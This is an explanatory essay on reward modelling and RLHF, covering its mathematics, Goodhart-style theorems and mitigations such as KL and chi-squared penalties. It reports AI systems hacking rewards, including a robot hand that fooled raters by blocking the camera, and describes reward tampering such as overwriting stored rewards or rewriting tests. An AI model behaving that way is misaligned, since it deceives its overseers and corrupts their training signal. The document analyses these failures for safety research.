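# Reward modelling with deep reinforcement learning: why it looks unsafe, how it might be made safer, and whether that research is worth doing

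## How a learned reward is used to train an agent

Reward modelling is a way to train an AI system for a task that nobody can define by formula. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. This is called deep reinforcement learning when a deep neural network chooses the actions. For language models, the whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a large part of why chatbots respond to a question instead of just continuing the text.

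Many safety researchers distrust reward modelling with deep reinforcement learning. A capable enough system might find behaviour that the reward model rates highly but people would hate, or it might come to pursue the score itself. Some of these researchers think that in very capable systems, either failure could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Whether they are right, and whether the method is worth repairing, depends a good deal on the details of how it works.

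### Policy, reward and return

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen or the conversation so far, and chooses an action, such as a joystick move or the next piece of a word. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole run, usually with later ones counting for less. With a discount of 1% a step, for example, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high returns more probable, and the designers' intentions affect this process only through the reward.

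In chess and Go, the reward can be based on who wins, but housework has no such obvious score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where a hand-written reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. Designers tend to reward whatever is easy to measure. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent playing a boat-racing game for points found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored an average of 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. Points along a route are a kind of reward shaping, which uses small intermediate rewards to make a distant goal easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) pointed out that such rewards can change which policy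 is best. They are harmless only in a special form where, roughly speaking, going round in a circle adds no reward overall.

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. The true reward is what the designers wanted that score to measure, and it usually does not exist as a number.

### The training loop

Reward modelling replaces the hand-written formula with one that a network learns from people. The loop has four steps, and then it repeats.

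First, the policy acts, software cuts pairs of short clips from the result, and a person picks the better clip in each pair, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. For a language model, each pair is two answers to the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores. On simulated robots, training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores, though neither was consistently better on Atari games.

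Next, the reward model has to turn these choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from pairwise contests. If $r(A)$ is the total reward that the network assigns to clip $A$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. If the network scored $A$ one point above $B$, the loss is 0.31 if the person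 chose $A$ and 1.31 if they chose $B$.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding fifty points to every score would not change its predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. The formula also approaches certainty as the gap between scores grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. To allow for this, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

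Then comes the reinforcement learning, with the reward model in the place of a game score. For language models the standard objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write it in their survey, is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference model, normally the same network before reinforcement learning. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the policy than under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength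 of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times likelier loses about 0.23 points of reward.

The policy is penalised for moving away from the reference because the reward model learned from a limited sample of behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. Staying near the reference keeps the policy in the range where the scores are meaningful. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) bases a remedy on the same idea, balancing pursuit of the proxy against closeness to a reference behaviour.

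However, the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, not on whether the policy gets better or worse. Differences in reward can also greatly outweigh it. The policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. As noted above, a one-point gap corresponds to a preference of only 73%. If the reward model overrates some odd kind of answer by that much, the low probability the reference model gives it may do little to stop the policy from producing it.

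The last step is to ask people to compare new clips, because the policy has changed and the old clips no longer show what it does. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. Jan Leike described a similar case from the Atari game *Hero* in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The agent stood close to a spider, started to shoot and turned away. The reward model scored the shot as a likely hit, but the spider survived, so the agent could repeat the sequence. A person who keeps watching can mark such clips down, and the next version of the reward model then stops rewarding the behaviour.

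### Atari games, a backflip and a robot hand

People had trained agents from human ratings well before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach. Their agents learned from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. The raters, mostly contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, took three to five seconds over each pair. Each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time, and the raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

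On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the real reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved substantially on most of them, but the *Qbert* agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game *Enduro*, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's own score, because random exploration seldom gets an agent past another car and raters gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

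In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no standard reward, from about 900 comparisons that took a person under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

The same post describes a failure that safety researchers still bring up. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The algorithm worked as designed and the reward model learned what the raters approved, but the raters were wrong about what they saw. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. That kind of fix only works when someone has noticed the problem and knows of a visual aid that exposes it. In all the 2017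 tasks, a layperson could tell good performance from bad within seconds, and in the games and most of the robot tasks the experimenters could also check against the real score. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method needs little human feedback, but weak evidence about how it performs on work that people find hard to judge.

### The 2018 agenda

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind turned these results into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They wanted to build agents that behave as their users intend, eventually including agents of superhuman ability. Their central idea was to separate learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the agent does through reinforcement learning. The user then judges results without having to work out which of many earlier actions produced them.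 A better agent can also be used in the same setup when one becomes available.

The programme rests on two assumptions. The first is that a network can learn what users intend accurately enough. The second is that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Most people can recognise a backflip, for example, but few can do one. For work too hard to judge unaided, the paper proposes that already trained agents help the judge. It also gives a small existence proof that if any acceptable course of behaviour exists, some reward function brings it about, for instance one that rewards the agent if and only if everything it has done so far is acceptable. The proof is correct but has almost no practical use, as the paper more or less concedes, because it leaves open whether a real network can represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of data, and apply it correctly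 in situations the data did not cover.

They expected five difficulties:

- The amount of feedback. Nobody knew how many judgements a complicated task would need. The authors thought it possible that agents which already have concepts such as fairness or cooperation would need far fewer.
- The distribution of feedback. Networks predict reliably only on inputs like the ones they learned from, yet a reward model has to be right about situations the agent has never visited, if it is to steer the agent towards the good ones and away from the bad.
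- Reward hacking, on which more below.
- Unacceptable outcomes. A simulator can restart after any disaster. A cooking robot that uses a poisonous ingredient cannot, so the agent must learn about some mistakes without ever making them.
- The reward-result gap. Even with a correct reward model, the policy may end up behaving as if it were optimising something else.

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *RubricArmor* (2026), following an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, reserves it for cases where increasing the proxy reduces the true objective. When training has merely continued past the point where the proxy and the true objective diverge, the usual term is over-optimisation. Leike and colleagues noted that these problems are hard to prevent in practice because exploiting a loophole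 and finding a brilliant solution can look alike from outside. Their example of a brilliant solution is move 37 in AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A reward model that penalised all strange behaviour would have penalised that move too. They said that possibly the greatest weakness of their approach is the question of whether better reward models can prevent such exploitation in practice.

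They distinguished reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process that produces its reward, from ordinary reward hacking, in which it only exploits that process. An agent might tamper by corrupting the feedback, blocking or faking the observations that the reward model receives, editing the code, or overwriting the reward value stored in memory. In *Super Mario World* a player can execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could give itself a higher score. They found the examples of 2018 somewhat contrived, but recognized that tampering would need a different kind of remedy. A more accurate reward model would not stop an agent that can bypass it, so the software and hardware must be secure.

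In their research agenda, Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. They said that carrying out the agenda would not solve alignment, and they sought only enough trust to say that new systems are better aligned than current ones.

### What supplies the reward in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. A language model acting as an "AI judge" can replace the human rater without changing the mathematics. This is cheap, but as Wang and colleagues observe, the policy is then trained toward one model's approximation of what people want, including that model's blind spots. A written rubric narrows the judge's discretion by breaking quality down into explicit criteria. The judge assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach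 depends heavily on how good the judge is. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), rubric rewards have become a standard method for tasks without checkable answers.

When answers can be checked automatically, a program can score them by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, called verifiable reward, as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses a version in which the policy produces a group of answers to one prompt and training compares each answer's score with those of the rest of the group. The developers of the model Mellum2 use only verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in their data has an automatic check, and that a learned reward model would have added noise that might have overwhelmed the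 signal.

Few general-purpose systems can rely on rule-based rewards alone. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had only such rewards, reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed languages. For its successor R1, DeepSeek added later stages of fine-tuning and preference learning. DeepSeek-V4 also went beyond rule-based rewards. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical summary of that model, describes reinforcement learning for specialists in mathematics, code and agent work, with a generative reward model (one that is itself a language model) for tasks that are hard to verify. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, among others, as signs that rubrics, generative judges and programmatic checks are all useful in large-scale training. It is less clear how much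 weight each gets.

Using a reward that isn't learned, such as a unit test, mostly avoids one problem with reward models, whose output can become arbitrary on inputs unlike their training data. A unit test runs the same checks on unusual code as on any other. But an agent can still exploit flaws in the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess with made-up reasoning the same reward as a proof. Tampering is, if anything, a greater risk, because an agent that writes code often works on the same machine as the tests and may be able to rewrite them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites reports of reward hacking under both learned and verifiable rewards, and early signs of it under rubrics, where models padded their answers with long self-assessments that led the judge to overrate them.

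For AI judges there is a neat way to see why more data does not cure the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The last term is random noise, which averages out over many samples. $B$ is bias, such as extra reward for long or flattering answers, and it does not average out. Training raises $J$ in whichever way is easiest, which is often by increasing $B$. *Rubric Dropout* reports a result consistent with this. It trained models on medical and scientific rubrics, had a second, stronger judge grade the answers as well, and found that the policy learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

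### Whether the reward is right, and what the policy learns from it

The problems of biased judges and hidden hands concern whether the reward is right. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this outer alignment, and its test is whether we would like a model that really was trying to maximise the reward. Inner alignment is the separate question of what the policy learns from the reward. Training selects for behaviour that scored well in the situations that came up, but it does not install the reward function in the policy as a goal.

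Suppose a delivery robot trains only in buildings where the exit has a green sign above it, and its reward is correctly defined as reaching the exit. A robot that heads for exits and one that heads for green signs would earn identical returns in training, but they would behave differently in a building with a green sign over the canteen. Nobody could tell beforehand which goal the robot had learned by inspecting the reward. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. The robot is still competent, unlike in most of the cases that Leike and colleagues list under the reward-result gap, such as too little exploration or stalled training. Goal misgeneralisation also casts doubt on their claim that, with their method, anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for.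 That follows only if the policy learned to pursue the reward rather than something that coincided with it in training.

Authors do not always distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. Wang and colleagues, for instance, list the first as a near-synonym for the second. But the two problems need different remedies. Better raters, better rubrics and automatic checks all improve the reward, but the robot could still follow green signs even if the reward were flawless. Conversely, a policy that has learned to pursue exactly what its reward model scores highly is dangerous in proportion to the reward model's mistakes.

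In a June 2019 comment under the post *Let's talk about convergent rationality*, David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 agenda, gave reward modelling with deep reinforcement learning as an example of an "unsafe-looking" approach. He recommended giving relatively more priority to making such approaches safer.

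## What mathematics says about optimising an imperfect reward

The suspicion that reward modelling is unsafe is partly mathematical. It goes back to Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Marilyn Strathern later popularised the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since many measures stay useful as targets. Researchers have tried to establish formally when the law holds.

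El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error. To model optimisation, they keep only the cases where the proxy exceeds some threshold and then raise the threshold. They call the law weak when further optimisation has no effect on the goal, and strong when it lowers the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the goal keeps rising even though proxy and goal no longer correlate among the cases above the threshold.

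The benign form occurs when goal and error are normally distributed. If they are also independent, with variances $a$ and $b$, the average goal among cases where the proxy exceeds a high threshold $m$ is about $\frac{a}{a+b}\,m$. With equal variances, half of each extra point on the proxy is, on average, a gain in the goal. Correlation between goal and error changes the fraction, but it stays positive as long as the proxy correlates positively with the goal. So a normally distributed proxy that works on ordinary cases still works at the extremes, only less efficiently. This depends on the error behaving the same way at the extremes as in the middle. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where it doesn't, in which the largest errors accompany the worst outcomes and the average goal falls to its minimum as the threshold rises.

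### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, including David Krueger (2022), looked for proxies that are safe however hard anyone optimises them. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, no algorithm can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

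The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

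The safe version stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time earns less on the proxy (0.4) but is worth more (1.4). The main theorem generalises this to any problem with a finite number of situations and actions. It applies to any set of policies that includes at least one whose action probabilities can be adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

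This holds because a policy's expected return is linear in its visit counts. It is the sum, over situations and actions, of the reward there times the expected (discounted) number of visits. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction in the space of visit counts, and return rises as a policy moves that way. If one function rises to the north and another to the north-east, a step to the west-north-west gains on the first and loses on the second. Such a step exists unless the two directions are the same. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help, because that set also has volume and so leaves room for such steps. Language models sample their words at random, so the theorem's discouraging case applies to them.

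For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in that result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no proxy can be partly faithful. The paper also derives the main theorem from a more general one, by showing that a reversal must exist wherever some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. It then extends the result to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Such an agent can go wrong in the same way even when its reward is correct, and there is no general guarantee even for a finite list of policies.

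Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "are almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows from the theorem, but the second is a stretch. A reward is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training never comes near either. A reward that is wrong by a ten-thousandth of a point in one situation is hackable, yet optimising it would do almost no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that its reward would give no credit for doing so. Their modest practical advice is to use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it.

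### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which a reward that ranks outcomes wrongly can lead to unlimited harm. In its model, a person values several features of the world and always wants more of each, but the reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and the agent keeps increasing its reward for as long as it can.

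If this process settles down, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because the agent can trade whatever remains of it for a little more of a feature the reward includes. One example in the paper is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best arrangement has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If it started with a diverse feed and a contented community, that may well be worse than no optimisation. The early trades can still be good, so value can rise before it falls.

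For the loss to be unlimited, two conditions must hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, typically because of diminishing returns. Second, some feature that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level.

The model makes the strong assumption that all features compete with one another, so it does not cover an omitted feature that improves along with the rewarded ones, as when code that passes more tests is also easier to maintain. A reward model fitted to people's overall judgements also leaves out less than a hand-written formula does. It leaves out whatever the raters fail to see, such as the gap between the robot's hand and the object in OpenAI's grasping experiment.

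Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove guarantees for two remedies. If the agent can hold every omitted feature constant, gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. The person can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. If the agent might be wasteful, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

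These results give some theoretical support for collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a related theorem, that the best policy under a repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a person who can see the whole state of the world and knows what matters most in it. They also note that the agent must not hinder the revisions, which raises the separate question of the agent's incentives.

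### Why a small average error is not enough

Reward models are roughly right on most answers and wrong on some, rather than missing certain features entirely. Developers usually judge these models by how well they predict comparisons not used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a good result on that test guarantees little once optimisation has changed the answers the policy gives.

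A small example shows how bad this can get. Suppose a model has four kinds of answer to a prompt. Before reinforcement learning it gives a poor answer 30% of the time, a decent one 50%, an excellent one 19.99%, and an odd string of text 0.01% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1, 2 and −2. Compare two reward models:

- One has a rare, huge error. It scores the three ordinary kinds perfectly but gives the odd string 6 instead of −2.
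- The other has small, even errors. It is off by 0.4 on everything, overrating poor answers and the odd string and underrating the other two.

On the model's original answers, the average error is 0.0008 for the reward model with the rare error and 0.4 for the other, which is 500 times as large. A test on a thousand answers would have a 90% chance of containing no odd string, and the first reward model would then appear flawless.

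With the rare error and $\beta = 0.5$, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, gives the odd string $0.0001 \times e^{12} \approx 16.3$, excellent answers $0.1999 \times e^{4} \approx 10.9$, decent ones 3.7 and poor ones 0.3. Dividing by the total of 31.2 puts the odd string at 52%. Relaxing the penalty step by step gives:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Rare huge error: proxy reward | Rare huge error: share of odd strings | Rare huge error: true value | Small even errors: true value |
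|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.90 | 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.12% | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.3% | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 52% | −0.23 | 1.59 |
| 0.25 | 6.00 | 99.98% | −2.00 | 1.93 |

The reward model with the rare error is better than the one with small, even errors until $\beta$ falls to 1. Below that, its policy collapses while its proxy reward climbs faster than before. The other policy keeps approaching the best possible value of 2.

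A limit on the largest error protects the second policy. If no score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the answer with the highest score is worth at most $2\varepsilon$ less than the best answer, because the scorer can overrate the first by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the second by at most $\varepsilon$. A limit on the average error is enough only if there is also a limit on how far the policy shifts. If training makes no answer more than $C$ times as likely as before, the average error grows at most $C$-fold. In the example, the odd string can become 10,000 times as likely, so the average error can grow from 0.0008 to $10{,}000 \times 0.0008 = 8$, the full error on that string.

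More recent theorems treat this shift explicitly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the total error by a sum of terms. One term measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the reward model's training data, and the others cover limited sampling and approximations in the KL penalty.

An error in the reward for a single state can also do great damage over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal worth a large reward $M$, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. It can also wait in a state that is useful for reaching the goal. If the proxy is correct everywhere except that it gives the useful state a reward of $M/20$, the agent does best on the proxy by staying there forever instead of going on to the goal.

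A less accurate reward model can improve a policy faster than a more accurate one if its scores for the policy's current answers are more spread out. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when those scores are nearly equal, even if the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

In the example, the collapse requires a large move away from the starting policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with some kinds of error, almost no movement is necessary. This happens when the reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Then, however high the target for average reward and however small the KL limit, some policy within the limit exceeds the target.

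Suppose the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$. Shifting 1% of the policy's probability onto answers that score above 1,000 adds about 10 or more to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Shifting a thousandth of a percent onto answers that score above a million also adds about 10 or more, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the chance of a reward above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, each of these shifts produces a divergence of about 10, because extreme answers are so rare to begin with that making them even slightly likely requires a large divergence.

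Such a policy behaves just like the original nearly all the time, so its true value hardly changes if true value has a light tail, but its proxy reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If error and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. This can fail if they are not independent. In one of the paper's examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. When the score threshold is high, almost every answer that passes it is a mediocre one with a lucky score. The paper gives the limiting average quality as 0, the overall mean. It should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, because the better mediocre answers pass the threshold more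 easily. Either way, quality stops improving while the proxy continues to rise.

To see which case real reward models fall into, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score too highly. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above average and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 while raising the average score by 0.02. They could not search every possible text, so this is evidence about two models and one search method.

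Light tails and independence together rule out over-optimisation in theory, yet OpenAI researchers had observed it in experiments with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are dependent, so that whatever earns an undeserved score also tends to make an answer worse. Their theorem also concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. They expect that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. How often and how badly training fails depends on how real errors are distributed and on the path training takes, neither of which can be derived from the theorems.

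### Limiting optimisation

The most obvious remedy is to stop early. Limiting a policy's KL divergence from its starting point limits how much its average true value can change, whatever the reward model's faults. If true values lie within a range of width $R$, a policy at divergence $D$ differs from the starting policy in average true value by at most $R\sqrt{D/2}$, by Pinsker's inequality. At $D = 0.02$, this bound is a tenth of the range.

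This is reassuring about a chatbot's average quality but less so about catastrophes, where $R$ is enormous. A divergence of 0.02 is enough to raise an action's probability from one in a billion to more than one in a thousand.

To choose a good stopping point rather than just a cautious one, a developer needs to know how true reward responds to optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. That answer is likely to be one that the reward model overrates, just as the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated the item, an effect known as the winner's curse. The paper proves that as $n$ grows, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Its algorithm,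 HedgeTune, looks for the turning point using a set of proxy and true scores.

The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their proxy score is between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is 0.30 with one sample, 0.39 with three, 0.03 with thirty and almost 1 with ten thousand, so it rises, falls and rises again. It does have a single peak if the true reward first rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. This pattern is plausible, but a developer would have to check it.

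### Penalising rare answers more heavily

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become. Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - 1\right]$$

At a chi-squared divergence of 0.02, an action with one chance in a billion can rise only to about one in 220,000.

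Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a guarantee on this quantity. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and they count it as reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's level. Writing $\rho$ for the correlation and measuring each gain over the base policy in standard deviations, they proved that

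$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder can inflate the proxy gain by at most its own standard deviation, $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, times the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

The bound is close to the real result in the four-answer example. With the rare, huge error, $\rho$ is 0.9935. At $\beta = 1$, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.42, and the real gain is 0.43. At $\beta = 0.5$, it allows a loss of up to 1.13, and the real loss is 1.12. A developer who knew $\rho$ would have known when to stop. But the odd string is the only reason $\rho$ is below 1, and a sample of a thousand answers would miss it nine times in ten. The developer would then estimate a perfect correlation and conclude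 that no penalty was necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that their theorem does not guarantee any improvement over the base policy, only a way to avoid doing worse.

They recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, not just in the actions it takes, because small changes in action can lead to very different situations over a long run. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step, because insulin costs money, drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations reached improved on the base policy there, but penalising changes in actions did not. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot giving a single reply. In their language-model test, chi-squared did slightly better than KL, but the difference was smaller than the spread of the KL results across repeated runs. They expect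 the distinction between actions and situations to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Changing the penalty also changes which policy is best. With a chi-squared penalty, an answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds some cut-off, rather than exponentially with reward as it does under KL, and answers below the cut-off get zero probability. In the four-answer example with the rare error, a cut-off of 1 gives a true value of 1.99, while no KL weight gets above about 1.35. Raising the cut-off to 2 still leaves only odd strings, so the chi-squared penalty widens the range of safe settings but doesn't prevent a sudden collapse outside it.

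*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and a close relative of chi-squared. It proves that, for orders above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits how far the reward can rise, even with many kinds of heavy tail. In those cases, a policy cannot earn unlimited reward with almost no divergence. The theorem does not cover tails as heavy as the $1/x^3$ example, and it limits only how much the proxy reward can rise, without guaranteeing anything about true value.

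### Pessimism about uncertain scores

Penalties on distance treat every unfamiliar answer alike, including the brilliant ones. Pessimism instead lowers the score of an answer according to how unsure the reward model is about it. Suppose that for every answer $y$ the developer has a margin $b(y)$ at least as large as the reward model's error, and trains on $r(y) - b(y)$. This adjusted score never exceeds the true value. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that maximises it and $\pi^*$ is any other policy, then

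$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b(y)]$$

where $V$ is average true value. The loss depends only on how uncertain the reward model is about the answers that the good policy $\pi^*$ gives. Huge errors elsewhere do no harm, as long as the margins there are equally huge. In the four-answer example, a margin of 8 on the odd string and 0 on everything else would recover the best policy exactly.

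*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a guarantee for a method that chooses pessimistically among sampled answers, using a chi-squared penalty. The method's regret, its shortfall from a good comparison policy, is within a constant factor of the smallest any method can achieve. This regret depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, roughly how often the original model already produces the kind of answers the good policy would give. With a fixed penalty weight, drawing more samples does not weaken the guarantee, whereas plain best-of-$n$ can get worse as $n$ grows.

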